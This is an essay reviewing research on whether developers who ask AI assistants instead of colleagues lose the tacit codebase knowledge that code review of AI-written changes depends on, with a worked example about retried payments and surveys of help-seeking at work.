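# Asking AI Instead of Colleagues: Do Developers Keep the Tacit Code Knowledge That Review Needs?

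## The question, and the argument behind the worry

Software developers learn much of what they know about a program from colleagues who worked on it before them. They ask why a piece of code looks odd, or what broke the last time somebody changed it. They now take many of these questions to an AI assistant, which answers at once and spares them from admitting to a colleague that they are stuck. Developers have also begun to let AI write their code, so more of their own work is checking it. The worry is that developers who ask each other less may, in a few years, know too little about their own software to notice when AI has got it wrong.

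### How a change enters a codebase

A codebase is all the source code of a product or system, with its history. In most companies many people work on the same codebase, so a developer usually changes a separate copy rather than the live version. The developer then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring the change into the codebase. Anyone on the team can see which lines would be removed and which would be added. Automated tests, which are small programs that run the code and check that it does what it should, usually run at this stage. The next step is code review, in which someone reads the proposed change and may comment on it, reject it or approve it. After approval, a developer merges the change into the codebase, and from there it goes out to users.

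Tests catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for. Reviewers are there partly to find the rest, but review has other benefits too. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists passing on knowledge, introducing newcomers and keeping the team aware of what is changing. It also describes review as demanding work, limited by how much attention reviewers have. The size of a change and how it is spread across files affect the reviewer's workload and how many defects they find.

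### From writing code to reviewing it

A coding agent is an AI assistant that edits files, runs code and proposes whole changes by itself. The developer describes the result they want in ordinary language, the agent writes the change and opens a pull request, and a person decides what to do with it.

This way of working spread quickly during 2026. Rojas (2026) reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that more than 40% of the September pull requests on GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code, began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub can count only the agents it detects, so the true share is probably higher. But it counted pull requests, not lines of code, and people may have since rewritten much of what an agent drafted. About 87% of the agent-started pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others,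 and changes across several files often give the reviewer more to follow.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, is further along. In the filing for its stock market listing in October 2026, it stated that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the company did not define a "contribution" or state how much of the generated code is used without human editing. Even so, Claude is clearly writing more of the code. Its share of the code in the company's products was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, according to The Decoder, and was above 80% by the second quarter of 2026.

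Anthropic is an extreme case because it sells coding agents, and 45 times as much code is surely not 45 times as much useful software. But no engineer reads 45 times as fast as in 2024, so either people now read each line much less closely or machines do part of the reading. Anthropic lists code review among the jobs in which Claude takes part, and says its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. This change was already under way in August 2025, when Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One estimated that more than 70% of the job had become reviewing and revising code.

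Agarwal and colleagues followed public projects on GitHub over time and found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that developers merged had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the level for human-written ones, about 14%. These figures predate the jump of the following summer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had set the agent to work; the corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that whether agents' changes appear to get more or less independent review than people's changes depends only on whether that developer is counted as an independent reviewer or as an author reviewing their own work. Either way, the developer did not write the code and has to judge it by what they know.

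### A payment that goes through late

Suppose an online shop takes payments through a bank. When a customer pays, the shop's software sends a payment request to the bank and waits, say, ten seconds for an answer. If none arrives, the request times out, and the software stops waiting and shows a message that the payment has failed. Customers complain, and a developer asks a coding agent to make payments more reliable. The agent chooses a common remedy, which is to send the request again after a timeout. It also writes tests in which a simulated bank ignores the first request and accepts the second, to check that the payment goes through. All tests pass. The pull request is short and easy to read, and the reviewer approves it.

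A timeout shows only that no answer came in time. The bank may still be working on the request, and this bank sometimes completes a payment after the shop has stopped waiting. In that case the shop sends a second request while the first is still in progress. The bank completes the first, treats the second as a new order and completes that too, so the customer pays twice. The tests could not have revealed this, because a simulation contains only the behaviour its maker knew about or thought of, and the simulated bank never completes a payment late.

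One colleague does know about the late payments, from an incident some years ago, and would have stopped the change. But nobody recorded the lesson in a comment, a test or a document. This is an example of tacit code knowledge, which is what developers know about a particular codebase that nobody has written down, such as the reasons for its design and the ways it fails. One engineer Anthropic interviewed described something similar, "intrinsic information that I just have" about the team's codebase. Claude would lack this information by default, and the engineer sometimes found it quicker to do the job by hand than to explain it all.

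Even without knowing about the incident, a good reviewer with general experience of payments would be uneasy about this change, because a payment request should never be repeated unless the bank can recognise the repeat. But that experience would not tell the reviewer whether this particular bank recognises repeats or really does complete payments late, and a reviewer with a long queue of pull requests may let a mild unease pass. The colleague has seen the problem happen and does not have to rely on general experience.

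### Five premises

Without an AI assistant, the developer in the example would probably have asked the team why so many payments time out and whether the code could just retry them. With some luck, the question would have reached the colleague who remembered the incident. The developer would then have avoided the mistake and learned about the late payments, and could have caught the same error in someone else's change a year later. With an assistant, the developer asks it instead, and the colleague never hears the question. The assistant's answer may be sensible and clear, but it leaves out the incident because the codebase has no record of it.

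Put generally, the argument has five premises:

1. Developers who have an AI assistant ask their colleagues less.
2. Colleagues' help passes on tacit code knowledge.
3. An AI assistant's help passes on less of it.
4. Reviewers need tacit code knowledge to catch some of the errors in AI-written code.
5. Nothing else makes up for the loss.

If all five are true, people and teams gradually lose review capacity, which is their ability to find the errors in a change by reviewing it.

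This argument differs from the more familiar worry that developers will become worse at programming. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" among its engineers: using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervision requires the coding skills that may atrophy when Claude does the coding. The five premises would hold even if nobody's programming skills declined, since an excellent programmer who has never heard of the late payments can still approve the retry. The argument also doesn't depend on what developers used to learn by working alone. One Anthropic engineer recalled that somebody who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code irrelevant to the problem, and builds up a picture of the whole system along the way. If that kind of learning is also declining, the problem is worse, but that is a separate loss with its own evidence.

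The conclusion also describes a slow process. For now, the colleague who remembers the incident still works there and may happen to review the right pull request. The team would feel the loss when that person leaves, or when there are too many changes for one person to see. A team could therefore lose review capacity for some time without more errors reaching its customers.

Agarwal and colleagues give a reason to take the matter seriously, though their material is opinion. They built their theory from blog articles and Reddit threads in which developers argue about review, and they treat these as arguments, not established fact. Some developers hold that human review is now the bottleneck, others that teams can do without it, and others that agents are quietly eroding the understanding that review used to build. Their theory is that whether coding agents make software better or worse depends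 on the team's expertise and how it organises review. The five premises amount to a claim that using AI may itself reduce one part of that expertise, which theories of this kind can easily take for granted.

Each premise can fail while the other four hold, and a single failure is enough to block the conclusion.

The claim that developers ask colleagues less requires substitution, meaning that developers ask an AI assistant questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague. Heavy use of an assistant does not establish this. One employee told Anthropic's interviewers that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude, but also that they asked far more questions than before. Someone who asks five times as many questions and takes 80% of them to Claude still asks colleagues as many as they used to. The share of questions going to the assistant is little evidence of substitution unless we know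 what would have happened to those questions without it.

Colleagues may teach less than the argument assumes. A busy one might answer the question about timeouts with a few corrected lines of code and no explanation, and the developer would have a working program but learn nothing about the bank. How much the developer learns also depends on whether they want to understand the problem or only want it fixed. The third premise is a comparison, so it could fail even if colleagues teach a great deal. An assistant can search a codebase and its history more thoroughly than most people will. If anyone had left a note about the late payments, the assistant might well have found it even if the colleagues had forgotten. The example assumes that nobody left one, but real codebases may contain more written traces than that.

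The fourth premise is modest because it covers only "some" errors. It would be false if tests and general skill caught everything that tacit code knowledge catches. It could also be true but hardly matter, if errors like the double charge were very rare compared with mistakes that any attentive reader can see. Nearly every other premise in the argument is also a matter of degree. If developers asked colleagues slightly fewer questions, in a team where such questions had taught people little, the premises would be true as worded but the team would lose almost nothing.

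The remaining premise, that nothing else makes up for the loss, is the broadest of the five because it denies that any remedy works well enough. Teams can write up their incidents. Review itself spreads knowledge, so developers who review more may learn some of what they no longer learn by asking colleagues. An AI reviewer might routinely flag every repeated payment request, even if no one on the team remembers why. The argument fails if these remedies together make up for enough of the loss, even if none of them does so alone.

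## What it costs to ask a colleague, and when asking teaches

The developer whose payments keep timing out can ask a colleague to fix the problem or to explain it. Either way, the colleague learns that the developer is stuck, so the developer may prefer to ask an AI assistant, even when the colleague knows more. Psychologists have studied these choices for decades, but mostly in schools, hospitals, call centres and laboratories, so their findings may not all apply to software teams.

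### What counts as asking for help

*The Impact of Help-Seeking on Individual Task Performance* (Bamberger and Geller, 2011) defines help-seeking as an informal activity in which people with a problem deliberately approach somebody they think is better equipped to deal with it. This definition covers only requests to people, but developers now make the same requests to AI assistants, so the term has to cover both.

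Developers seek help when they ask for something they need to do their work, such as why the bank is slow to respond. This differs from feedback-seeking, which means asking how well one is doing, for example whether one's last pull request was any good. Code review can provide both help and feedback, since a colleague may criticise a change and explain the bank's slow responses in the same comment.

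A developer who reads the documentation or searches the web doesn't reveal to anyone that they needed to look something up. Nobody else on the team hears about a question to an AI assistant either, but the developer can describe the problem and ask follow-up questions as they would with a colleague.

### Asking for the answer and asking how

In the early 1980s the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall argued that asking for help is a skill children use to solve problems, and not necessarily a sign that they depend too much on adults. She distinguished instrumental help-seeking, in which a child asks for just enough help to finish the task alone, from executive help-seeking, in which the child wants someone else to finish it.

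Arie Nadler, a social psychologist, later made a similar distinction for adults between autonomous help-seeking, in which people ask in order to learn how to solve the problem themselves, and dependent help-seeking, in which they ask the helper to solve it. According to Bamberger and Geller, people who see a hard task as a chance to get better tend to ask for explanations, while those who see it as a test of their ability tend to ask for the quickest solution.

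The same person can ask for explanations at some times and ready-made solutions at others. Bamberger and Geller measured both tendencies in call-centre staff and found a correlation of only −0.20, so people who often asked for explanations were only slightly less likely to ask for solutions. The wording of a request may not show which kind it is. "Can you have a look at this?" could be a request for an explanation or for a fix, and a helper in a hurry may simply fix the problem for someone who wanted an explanation.

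To see whether the difference affects job performance, Bamberger and Geller followed new agents in four call centres of an Israeli telecommunications firm. After a month in the job, the agents answered questions about how they usually dealt with challenges at work, which measured their autonomous and dependent tendencies. Six months later, they rated how much help they had sought from each team-mate in the past month. The firm's records gave the number of calls each agent handled per hour at both points. Of the 221 agents first surveyed, half had left by the second survey, almost all by choice, and the analysis covers 110 who stayed.

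*The impact of help seeking on individual task performance* (Geller and Bamberger, 2012), the published version, also reports that asking for more help was not associated with better or worse performance overall. Among agents with a strong autonomous tendency, though, more asking was associated with more calls an hour, after adjusting for their initial call rate, while among those with a weak autonomous tendency there was no clear association. Agents who scored low on the dependent tendency performed better the more they asked, but those who scored high did not. Among the 56 agents at the largest centre for whom sales figures were available, more asking was associated with higher sales for strongly autonomous agents and lower sales for weakly autonomous ones.

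These results fit the idea that people gain more from help when they ask in order to learn. But the questionnaire measured a general habit, and the researchers did not record what anyone asked or what they learned from the answer. Calls per hour is also a crude measure of understanding. Agents with a stronger autonomous tendency handled fewer calls overall, and Bamberger and Geller suggest this may be because curiosity slows people down in such a standardised job. A developer whose manager counts finished tasks could also look less productive, since an explanation takes longer than a fix.

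Dependent asking is sometimes the right choice. Bamberger and Geller give the example of a military trauma unit, where stopping to learn might do more harm than good. If the shop's payments fail completely at midnight, the developer should get the colleague to fix them and ask for the explanation in the morning.

### What the two kinds of asking do to a reputation

*Asking how to fish vs. asking for fish* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied how the two kinds of asking affect how competent employees feel, how competent their coworkers think they are, and how others rate their job performance. The paper reports a field study of employees, followed by three experiments in which participants responded to written scenarios.

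Employees who asked in order to learn felt more competent and, as a result, received better performance ratings. Asking others to solve their problems lowered employees' standing with coworkers, which led to worse ratings. The three experiments reproduced the core findings. This matters because weaker employees in a field study could both ask for more fixes and earn lower ratings, without the requests causing the ratings. An experiment can vary the request while keeping the person the same, although the request is then hypothetical.

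Asking to learn did not change how competent coworkers thought a person was, according to the University of Illinois, where two of the researchers worked. Chen told the Illinois News Bureau that this kind of asking signals independence and real interest in learning, and so helps build a better professional image, but the coworkers' ratings don't support that. They do suggest that a developer can ask a colleague to explain something without losing the colleague's respect.

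The kind of help people ask for depends partly on what makes their work hard. Liu and colleagues found that demands people see as a chance to learn or achieve led to more autonomous asking. Obstacles such as red tape, office politics and conflicting roles led to more dependent asking, especially among employees central to the workflow. A developer who starts out curious about the bank's behaviour may, after three days of chasing approvals, only want the problem fixed.

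### The status cost, real and feared

People who ask a colleague for help can lose standing, or fear losing it, because they show others that they need help. Lee's *Seeking Help in Times of Need*, which draws on Lee's own research from 1997 onwards, explains that people who ask for help admit that they lack some knowledge or experience, that they depend on someone else, and that the other person knows better. Organisations, meanwhile, promote people who look competent and independent. Lee reports that high-status people ask for less help than others when they face a challenge, because they fear losing power.

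Lee's main example is the Hubble Space Telescope's mirror, made by Perkin-Elmer. The company had brought back its retired technical director, Roderic Scott, to advise the team. When Scott knocked at the polishing room, the technicians turned up the radio and kept the door shut. As tests revealed worse and worse problems, the lead engineer restricted who could see the results, and the telescope went into space with a badly flawed mirror. A team might shut out an adviser for other reasons, such as a tight schedule, so the story is weak evidence about motives. But it does show that an available expert doesn't help a team that won't consult him.

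Other researchers think people overestimate how much status they lose by asking. Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer (2015), in *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice*, found that people hold back from asking for advice because they fear looking incompetent, when asking can make them look more competent. In one experiment, described in Florida Tech's *Seek Advice!*, the researchers told 170 participants that the study was about instant messaging with an anonymous partner in the room. After each participant worked on a brainteaser, some received a message asking whether they had any advice, and others received one saying only that the partner hoped it had gone well. Those who were asked for advice rated their partner as more competent. They were also more inclined to ask that partner for advice on a similar task, according to Scientific American's *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression*.

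The researchers attribute the effect to flattery. A request for advice makes the adviser feel clever, and the adviser assumes that someone who recognises a clever person must be fairly clever too. This would explain why people thought better of the asker when the task was difficult, when the asker had come to them personally rather than to somebody else, and when they were experts on the subject. Asking about easy matters did no harm, Brooks told Entrepreneur, but Government Executive (2015) reported that people who were asked about things they knew nothing of rated the asker as less competent.

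The advice experiments call for some caution because Gino co-authored them. In *Data Falsificada (Part 4)*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) completed a series setting out evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino co-authored. They added that, as far as they knew, none of Gino's co-authors had helped collect the data for those studies. This is a reason to want the result from other researchers as well, though it is not evidence against the advice experiments. *Seeking Help May Enhance Perceptions of Competence* (2026), on direct and indirect requests for help at work, suggests a similar result.

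Liu and colleagues found that some requests lower coworkers' opinion of the person asking, which seems to conflict with what Brooks and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that people were asking for different things. Someone who asks "Do you have any advice?" still does the work themselves, whereas a dependent request hands it to somebody else. The settings differ too. People may be flattered by one message from a stranger, but probably not by the tenth message in a week from the same colleague.

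Whether asking for help makes someone look less competent may also depend on who asks. Rosette, Mueller and Lebel (2015) had people judge a fictional company leader. Asking for help lowered the leader's competence rating when the leader was a man but made no difference when the leader was a woman, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Leadership Style That Can Make Men Look Inferior*.

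If the worry is that developers will ask AI instead of colleagues, the reaction they fear from a colleague matters more than the one they would get, because they have to decide whether to ask before they see it. A developer who wrongly expects to look foolish will avoid the conversation just as much as one who is right.

### How much asking the fear prevents

Mickeler, Khashabi and colleagues (2023) measured this fear in *Knowledge seeking and anonymity in digital work settings*. They invited 268 people, most of them students, to a laboratory in Munich and gave each of them 15 general-knowledge questions, paying 1.25 euros per correct answer. Participants could ask for help with a question for 10 cents. A computer then gave the correct answer with 80% probability. Otherwise it gave nothing, and the participant's own answer counted.

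Someone with a probability *q* of knowing the answer gains an average of 0.8 × (1 − *q*) × 1.25 = (1 − *q*) euros by asking, and asking costs 0.10 euros. Anyone who cared only about money and didn't mind risk would therefore ask whenever they were less than 90% sure.

Mickeler and colleagues then varied what others would find out about people's requests for help. One group knew that everybody in the session would see the requests, but without names. A second group knew that their first name and photograph would appear next to their requests. The third group's requests also appeared with names and photographs, and this group faced a second quiz, in which a randomly chosen judge set how much each of them could earn per correct answer. The judge had seen how often each person asked for help, but not their name or face, and earned more by giving the highest rates to the people likely to do well.

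Participants asked for help with 55% of the questions when they were anonymous, 49% when others could identify them, and 38% when their later earnings were also at stake. The helper was a computer, so reluctance to interrupt someone or owe them a favour cannot explain the drop.

The gap between the first two groups is less certain than the simple percentages suggest, because they don't account for gender. About two thirds of the anonymous group were women, compared with about half of each of the other groups, and Mickeler and colleagues found that women responded more strongly to anonymity. Their statistical models do account for gender. The larger gap, between the second and third groups, doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that people worry more about how asking might affect their pay than about embarrassment. Developers may have a similar worry about asking in a team chat channel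 that their manager reads.

In a second experiment, professionals imagined needing information from colleagues at work, and the same two factors again made them less willing to ask. Mickeler and colleagues also describe a large German manufacturer that set up an internal platform for questions. A year later, half of the employees surveyed had never posted anything, and another quarter had taken part at most three times. When asked why, employees repeatedly mentioned fear of looking incompetent in front of colleagues and management.

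These findings all concern questions that many people can see. Mickeler and colleagues point out that askers avoid most of the consequences when they can choose whom to ask, usually in private. Their percentages therefore probably overstate how much status a developer loses by quietly asking a friend at the next desk. The percentages are more relevant to large or remote teams, where a newcomer may not know whom to ask and has to put the question to everyone.

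### Whom people ask, and what they owe afterwards

Developers who can choose a helper may pick the person who is easiest to ask rather than the one who knows. Hofmann, Lei and Grant (2009) found that nurses had to see experts as accessible and trustworthy before asking them for help. If the colleague who remembers the late payments is a senior engineer with a full calendar and a short temper, the developer will probably ask somebody friendlier who joined last year.

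Even colleagues who are happy to help have their own work to do. In *With a grain of salt?*, a focus-group study of trainee family doctors in Australia, trainees usually first tried to solve a problem alone by going through patient records or searching online. If that failed, they considered whether the question could wait. Some stood in the corridor hoping to catch a supervisor between patients, which they jokingly called "hovering". Bamberger and Geller note that colleagues may come to see frequent requests as nagging and become less willing to help.

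Asking for help also creates an obligation to return it. Mueller and Kamdar, in *Why seeking help from teammates is a blessing and a curse*, studied 291 employees in one division of a multinational company. Those who asked team-mates for help were more creative, but had to spend some of their own time helping in return. Perlow and Weeks (2002), in *Who's helping whom?*, found that software engineers at an American site helped only those whose help they expected to need in future, while engineers doing the same type of work in India were more generous. The American practice puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because they have the most questions and the least to offer in return.

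Teams can make it easier to ask for help. Cleavenger and Munyon (2015), in *Overcoming The Help-Seeker's Dilemma*, found that people asked sooner when they were anonymous, when the group expected its members to help each other, and when their goals depended on one another. The second condition is close to what the Harvard organisational researcher Amy Edmondson calls psychological safety, a shared belief among team members that they can take risks in front of each other, such as admitting a mistake or asking a basic question. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Edmondson found more of this kind of learning behaviour in teams with more psychological safety. The study didn't randomly assign safety to teams, so the link may exist partly because teams come to feel safe when their members ask and nothing bad happens. If so, a team that stops asking could lose some of its safety.

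### What changes when the helper is an AI assistant

An AI assistant removes most of these burdens. It is available at midnight, asking it interrupts nobody's work, and the developer doesn't need to work out who knows about payments. Nobody on the team has to know that the developer asked. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent study by Zhai and Qu comparing help from AI with help from colleagues. People who turned to AI felt more autonomous and less indebted, which led them to seek more help from it.

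Developers can feel autonomous without practicing autonomous help-seeking. A developer who has an assistant write the whole fix may feel very independent, because no colleague was involved, and still have learned nothing about the problem. The discomfort of depending on a colleague at least reminds developers that they are relying on someone else.

Zhao's *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work* has the best evidence on who prefers AI for reasons of status. It reports on a survey that followed, over several rounds, more than 400 newcomers with less than six months at their organisation. Those who mainly wanted to avoid looking incompetent were more likely to seek help from AI. Those who mainly wanted to stand out as competent were more likely to ask colleagues, which let them show initiative while getting the work done. The second group seems to have recognised that a question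 can make a good impression, as Brooks and colleagues argued.

Zhao also found that help from AI let newcomers finish their work faster, while help from colleagues strengthened their social bonds and made them feel part of the organisation. Neither result is about what newcomers learned, and the newcomers were employees in general, not developers. A survey of this kind also can't establish that the choice of helper caused the difference.

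AI has probably drawn some anxious newcomers away from their colleagues. But others might have asked nobody before, for fear of looking incompetent, and struggled on alone or guessed. When they take those questions to an assistant, the team loses nothing. So although this fear supports the worry that AI displaces conversations between colleagues, it also weakens it, because the more the fear kept people quiet in the past, the fewer conversations there were to displace.

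People also ask AI because it is fast and convenient, and these reasons may matter more than embarrassment. ELMO Software, which sells HR software, surveyed 1,068 Australian employees in the first half of 2026. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?*, the main reasons they gave for going to AI first were speed (57%), convenience (44%) and better answers (44%). People may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they fear looking stupid. But if speed is the main attraction, developers would still take many questions to AI even if their team made them feel safe asking colleagues.

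Asking an AI assistant also has drawbacks. Developers have to explain much of the background that a colleague would already know, and they have to check the answer, which takes longest for those who know least about the subject. A new drawback is that using AI can lower a worker's standing. Chow and colleagues summarise several academic and industry studies in which people saw workers who used AI or admitted to it as lazier, less competent or less trustworthy, or were less keen to work with them. In a study by Atlassian, a maker of software for teams, employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the quality of the work was the same. The penalty also depended on the organisation's culture.

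Unlike the old penalty, this new one can usually be avoided by keeping quiet. A colleague always knows when a developer has asked them for help, but a developer can often use an assistant without mentioning it. In companies where everybody is expected to use coding agents, admitting to it may carry little stigma. So the penalty for using AI probably sends few developers back to their colleagues, and may instead lead them to hide where their answers came from. Some of the discomfort is private, however. In a survey of more than 1,200 US and UK employees reported by Harvard Business Review (2026), those who felt the psychological downsides of using AI more strongly used it less often and for less complex work, especially early in their careers.

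### Two ways to ask about the late payments

Suppose the developer writes to the team, "Payments keep timing out. Can someone fix it?" This is a dependent request, and some colleagues may think a little less of the developer for it. If the colleague who remembers the incident picks it up, they know not to resend the payment blindly, and write a change that first asks the bank whether the original payment went through. But the developer sees only that the complaints have stopped. A year later, the developer could still approve a change elsewhere in the codebase that resends a payment without checking.

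If the developer instead asks, "Why do so many payments time out, and could we just send them again?", the same colleague has reason to describe the incident. The developer then learns about the late payments and whom to ask about the bank next time. The developer would lose no respect by asking this, according to the findings of Liu and colleagues, and might gain some, according to those of Brooks and colleagues, because the question is hard and went to an expert.

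Asking an AI assistant the first question leads to the change that charges customers twice. The second question would probably get a good general answer. A capable assistant would warn against a simple retry, and might suggest attaching a unique reference to each payment so that the bank can recognise a repeat. That advice applies to every bank the developer deals with. The developer still doesn't know how this bank behaves, but they know that they need to find out, which they wouldn't have learned if a colleague had silently fixed the problem.

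They might then ask a colleague a much better question: "Does our bank recognise repeated payments?" Zhao recommends that employers have newcomers ask AI first, to make the later conversation with a colleague more productive. This works only if that conversation happens, and a developer who already has a plausible answer has less reason to interrupt anyone.

The effect therefore depends largely on which questions developers take to the assistant. If Liu et al. are right that colleagues punish dependent requests, developers have most to gain by taking those to an assistant, which doesn't punish them. In the best case, assistants would take over requests for quick fixes, which taught developers little, and leave colleagues more time for "why" questions. But an assistant makes it easy to keep asking for fixes and never learn to do without them. It will also answer "why" questions just as readily,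 whether or not it has information about the incident.

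## Whether developers ask AI in place of colleagues

The argument's first premise is that developers who have an AI assistant ask their colleagues less. This is easy to confuse with the claims that developers now ask AI first and that they now ask colleagues about different things, but any of the three can be true without the others.

When developers ask colleagues fewer questions because an AI assistant answers some of them, the loss of tacit code knowledge could be anything from nothing to nearly everything, depending on which questions the assistant answers. Suppose a developer used to ask colleagues ten questions a week, six about programming in general and four about the team's own code. If the developer now tries the assistant first but still takes every question to a colleague, the total doesn't change. If the assistant settles the six general questions, the total falls to four, and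 colleagues still hear every question about the team's code. If it instead settles two general questions and all four about the code, the total also falls to four, but colleagues hear no questions about the code.

### Asking AI first

The claim that developers ask AI before colleagues has the best support. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 developers at two California offices of the software company SAP over four days. Before the study began, the typical participant agreed that they turned to AI for feedback more quickly than to team-mates, and gave the same answer about the ordinary working days that followed.

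The participants went to AI first even though they didn't think its feedback was better. Before the working days studied, the typical participant disagreed that AI's feedback was more helpful than a team-mate's for solving a current problem. On those days, the typical answer was undecided. Brandebusemeyer et al. conclude that team-mates still give somewhat better feedback but that AI is easier to ask. This is a rough measure, based on 22 people and two statements, but the shift from "disagree" to "undecided" may mean that team-mates' advantage looks smaller in daily work than in general opinion.

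Developers were asking AI instead of colleagues before coding agents arrived. Ulfsnes, Moe and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 people in software work for *Transforming Software Development with Generative AI* and found that they were using AI for help instead of asking co-workers. In *An Exploration of How Generative AI Affects Workflow and Collaboration*, Salomon, Chin and colleagues (2025) found that students working in teams on a software engineering course often asked AI before asking their team-mates, and collaborated less directly as a result. Anthropic also reported that its employees now first ask Claude the questions they once took to colleagues.

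Some developers ask AI first and a colleague afterwards. One SAP participant described starting a problem with AI, then turning to "human opinions and context" once the groundwork was done. A developer quoted in *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a paper on small and medium-sized Italian firms, found discussions with colleagues more effective after exploring an unfamiliar topic with an assistant. Zhao recommends this order for newcomers.

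### Whether colleagues hear fewer questions

Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does GenAI change when and how teammates talk to each other?* summarises a study that addressed the question of substitution almost directly. The researchers followed 30 professional developers for 5 to 12 days each and collected 834 short responses, some during work and some at the end of the day. They interviewed 22 of these developers, then surveyed 131 others to check whether the patterns held more widely. The study is very probably *From Disruptions to Discussions* (2026), whose lead author, Marie Salomon, also led the research on students.

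In the survey, 51% of developers said they now ask AI for technical help they would once have asked a person for. Unlike figures for general AI use, this is evidence that developers are substituting AI for people, but it doesn't show how many questions each developer has moved to AI. Someone who has moved one question a month would give the same answer as someone who has moved nearly all of them.

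If developers were taking a great many questions to AI instead of colleagues, those colleagues should be getting interrupted less. Responses collected during the working day did point to fewer interruptions, but the survey was much less clear, with 28% agreeing that interruptions had dropped, 32% disagreeing and 40% neutral. Developers on teams that had built AI fully into their work were more likely to report a drop. Colleagues interrupt each other for many reasons besides questions, and AI may have added some, such as extra pull requests to review. So questions to colleagues may well have fallen without people noticing much difference in interruptions, but the survey is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in such questions.

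Anthropic's interviews are similarly mixed. About half of the employees said their team collaborated as before. One of the others said they depended on their team 80% less, but called the remaining 20% "crucial" and still went to colleagues for it. Employees also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. Most questions that come up in such work would not otherwise have been asked, so asking Claude doesn't take them away from colleagues.

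The people who used to answer questions can notice a change that the askers don't. One senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior people came with questions less often, but added that they now got better answers and learned faster. Another employee disliked how often colleagues respond to a question with "have you asked Claude?" Developers who get that reply aren't always choosing to ask AI instead of a colleague. They may also lose status by going straight to a colleague, because it can look as if they haven't tried. Chow and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that AI could discourage questions in this way by raising what people think they ought to manage alone.

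These interviews come from the company that sells the assistant. The answers were not anonymous, and the interviewees were the first 53 people to respond. They were describing the models of August 2025, which were much weaker than today's, so developers could now be taking more of their questions to AI instead of colleagues.

Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI*, heard about the same change in companies that don't build AI models. In February 2026 they interviewed 13 software professionals from one team at each of four companies. An intern with a year's experience described asking AI instead of colleagues and working mostly alone. A test lead with 14 years' experience missed the exchange of experience that used to happen around code. Another intern was more positive, saying that asking AI spared busier people a lot of basic questions.

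Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that peer learning and mentoring have weakened. But a software engineer on the test lead's team described colleagues opening an AI chat during a group discussion to see what it would suggest. Everyone present then hears the question and can correct the answer. Both accounts could be true, since a team may talk less overall and use AI when it does talk. The difference between them also shows how much an interview study depends on who is interviewed. A sample of 13 people, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, cannot establish how common either experience is.

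The main evidence against AI replacing consultation with colleagues comes from *When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 152 software professionals who use AI tools. The study starts from the theory of transactive memory, a group's shared knowledge of which member knows what. Team members keep that knowledge up to date largely by consulting each other, so AI could damage it by taking over those consultations. But respondents who used AI more also consulted colleagues more to seek and share expertise. AI use was unrelated to how often they interacted to coordinate work.

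This counts against the idea that the heaviest users of AI have withdrawn from their teams. It doesn't establish that AI leads people to consult colleagues more, or even that they consult them as often as before. The survey compared different people at one point in time, and curious developers with hard problems probably ask both AI and colleagues more. Those developers may still have asked colleagues more often three years ago. Annunziata et al. also link the benefit to discerning use of AI, which may be more common among people who were already good at using their colleagues' knowledge.

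### An experiment on willingness to ask

Surveys and interviews rely on people remembering what they used to do. Chow and colleagues avoided this problem by using written scenarios that differed in whether the worker in the scenario had used AI. They gave these to 248 knowledge workers in the United States, in jobs such as analysis, software development and project management.

Each participant read ten scenarios about tasks for a presentation due the same day, usually eight in which they had used an AI assistant and two in which they had not. After each scenario, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they would value a particular colleague's feedback on the task, that they would seek it, and that they would actively incorporate it. Chow and colleagues averaged the three ratings to measure help-seeking. They discarded a few answers given in under ten seconds, which left 2,444 rated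 scenarios.

Help-seeking was 0.24 points lower with AI, with a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. That is as if one participant in four had moved down a step on the scale and the rest had not changed their answers. The size of the drop depended on the task:

| Task in the scenario | Drop in help-seeking with AI | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming (coming up with ideas) | 0.41 | Yes |
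| Proofing (getting feedback on the work) | 0.26 | Yes |
| Assurance (having one's view of the task confirmed) | 0.17 | No |
| Search (finding information) | 0.12 | No |

The results for assurance and search don't rule out a small drop with AI. Only 475 of the rated scenarios were without AI, or roughly 120 for each task, which is too few to detect such a drop reliably.

The drop was smallest for search, even though looking up information is the most obvious use of AI. Participants were less inclined to involve a colleague in a search than in any other task, so AI had less help from colleagues to replace. Several said they didn't want to bother people with something they could find themselves. For brainstorming, by contrast, one participant expected better results from AI than from co-workers. Chow and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a list of ideas is good enough, so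 a polished list from an assistant can make further help seem unnecessary when it isn't.

The researchers also varied how the worker had used the assistant. It made no significant difference whether AI had only assisted with the task or had done it for the worker, or whether the assistant had only general knowledge or could also use the company's documents, past projects and messages. Participants were no more inclined to ask a colleague when the assistant lacked access to company information, which gives some reason to doubt that developers will turn to colleagues whenever the assistant lacks local information.

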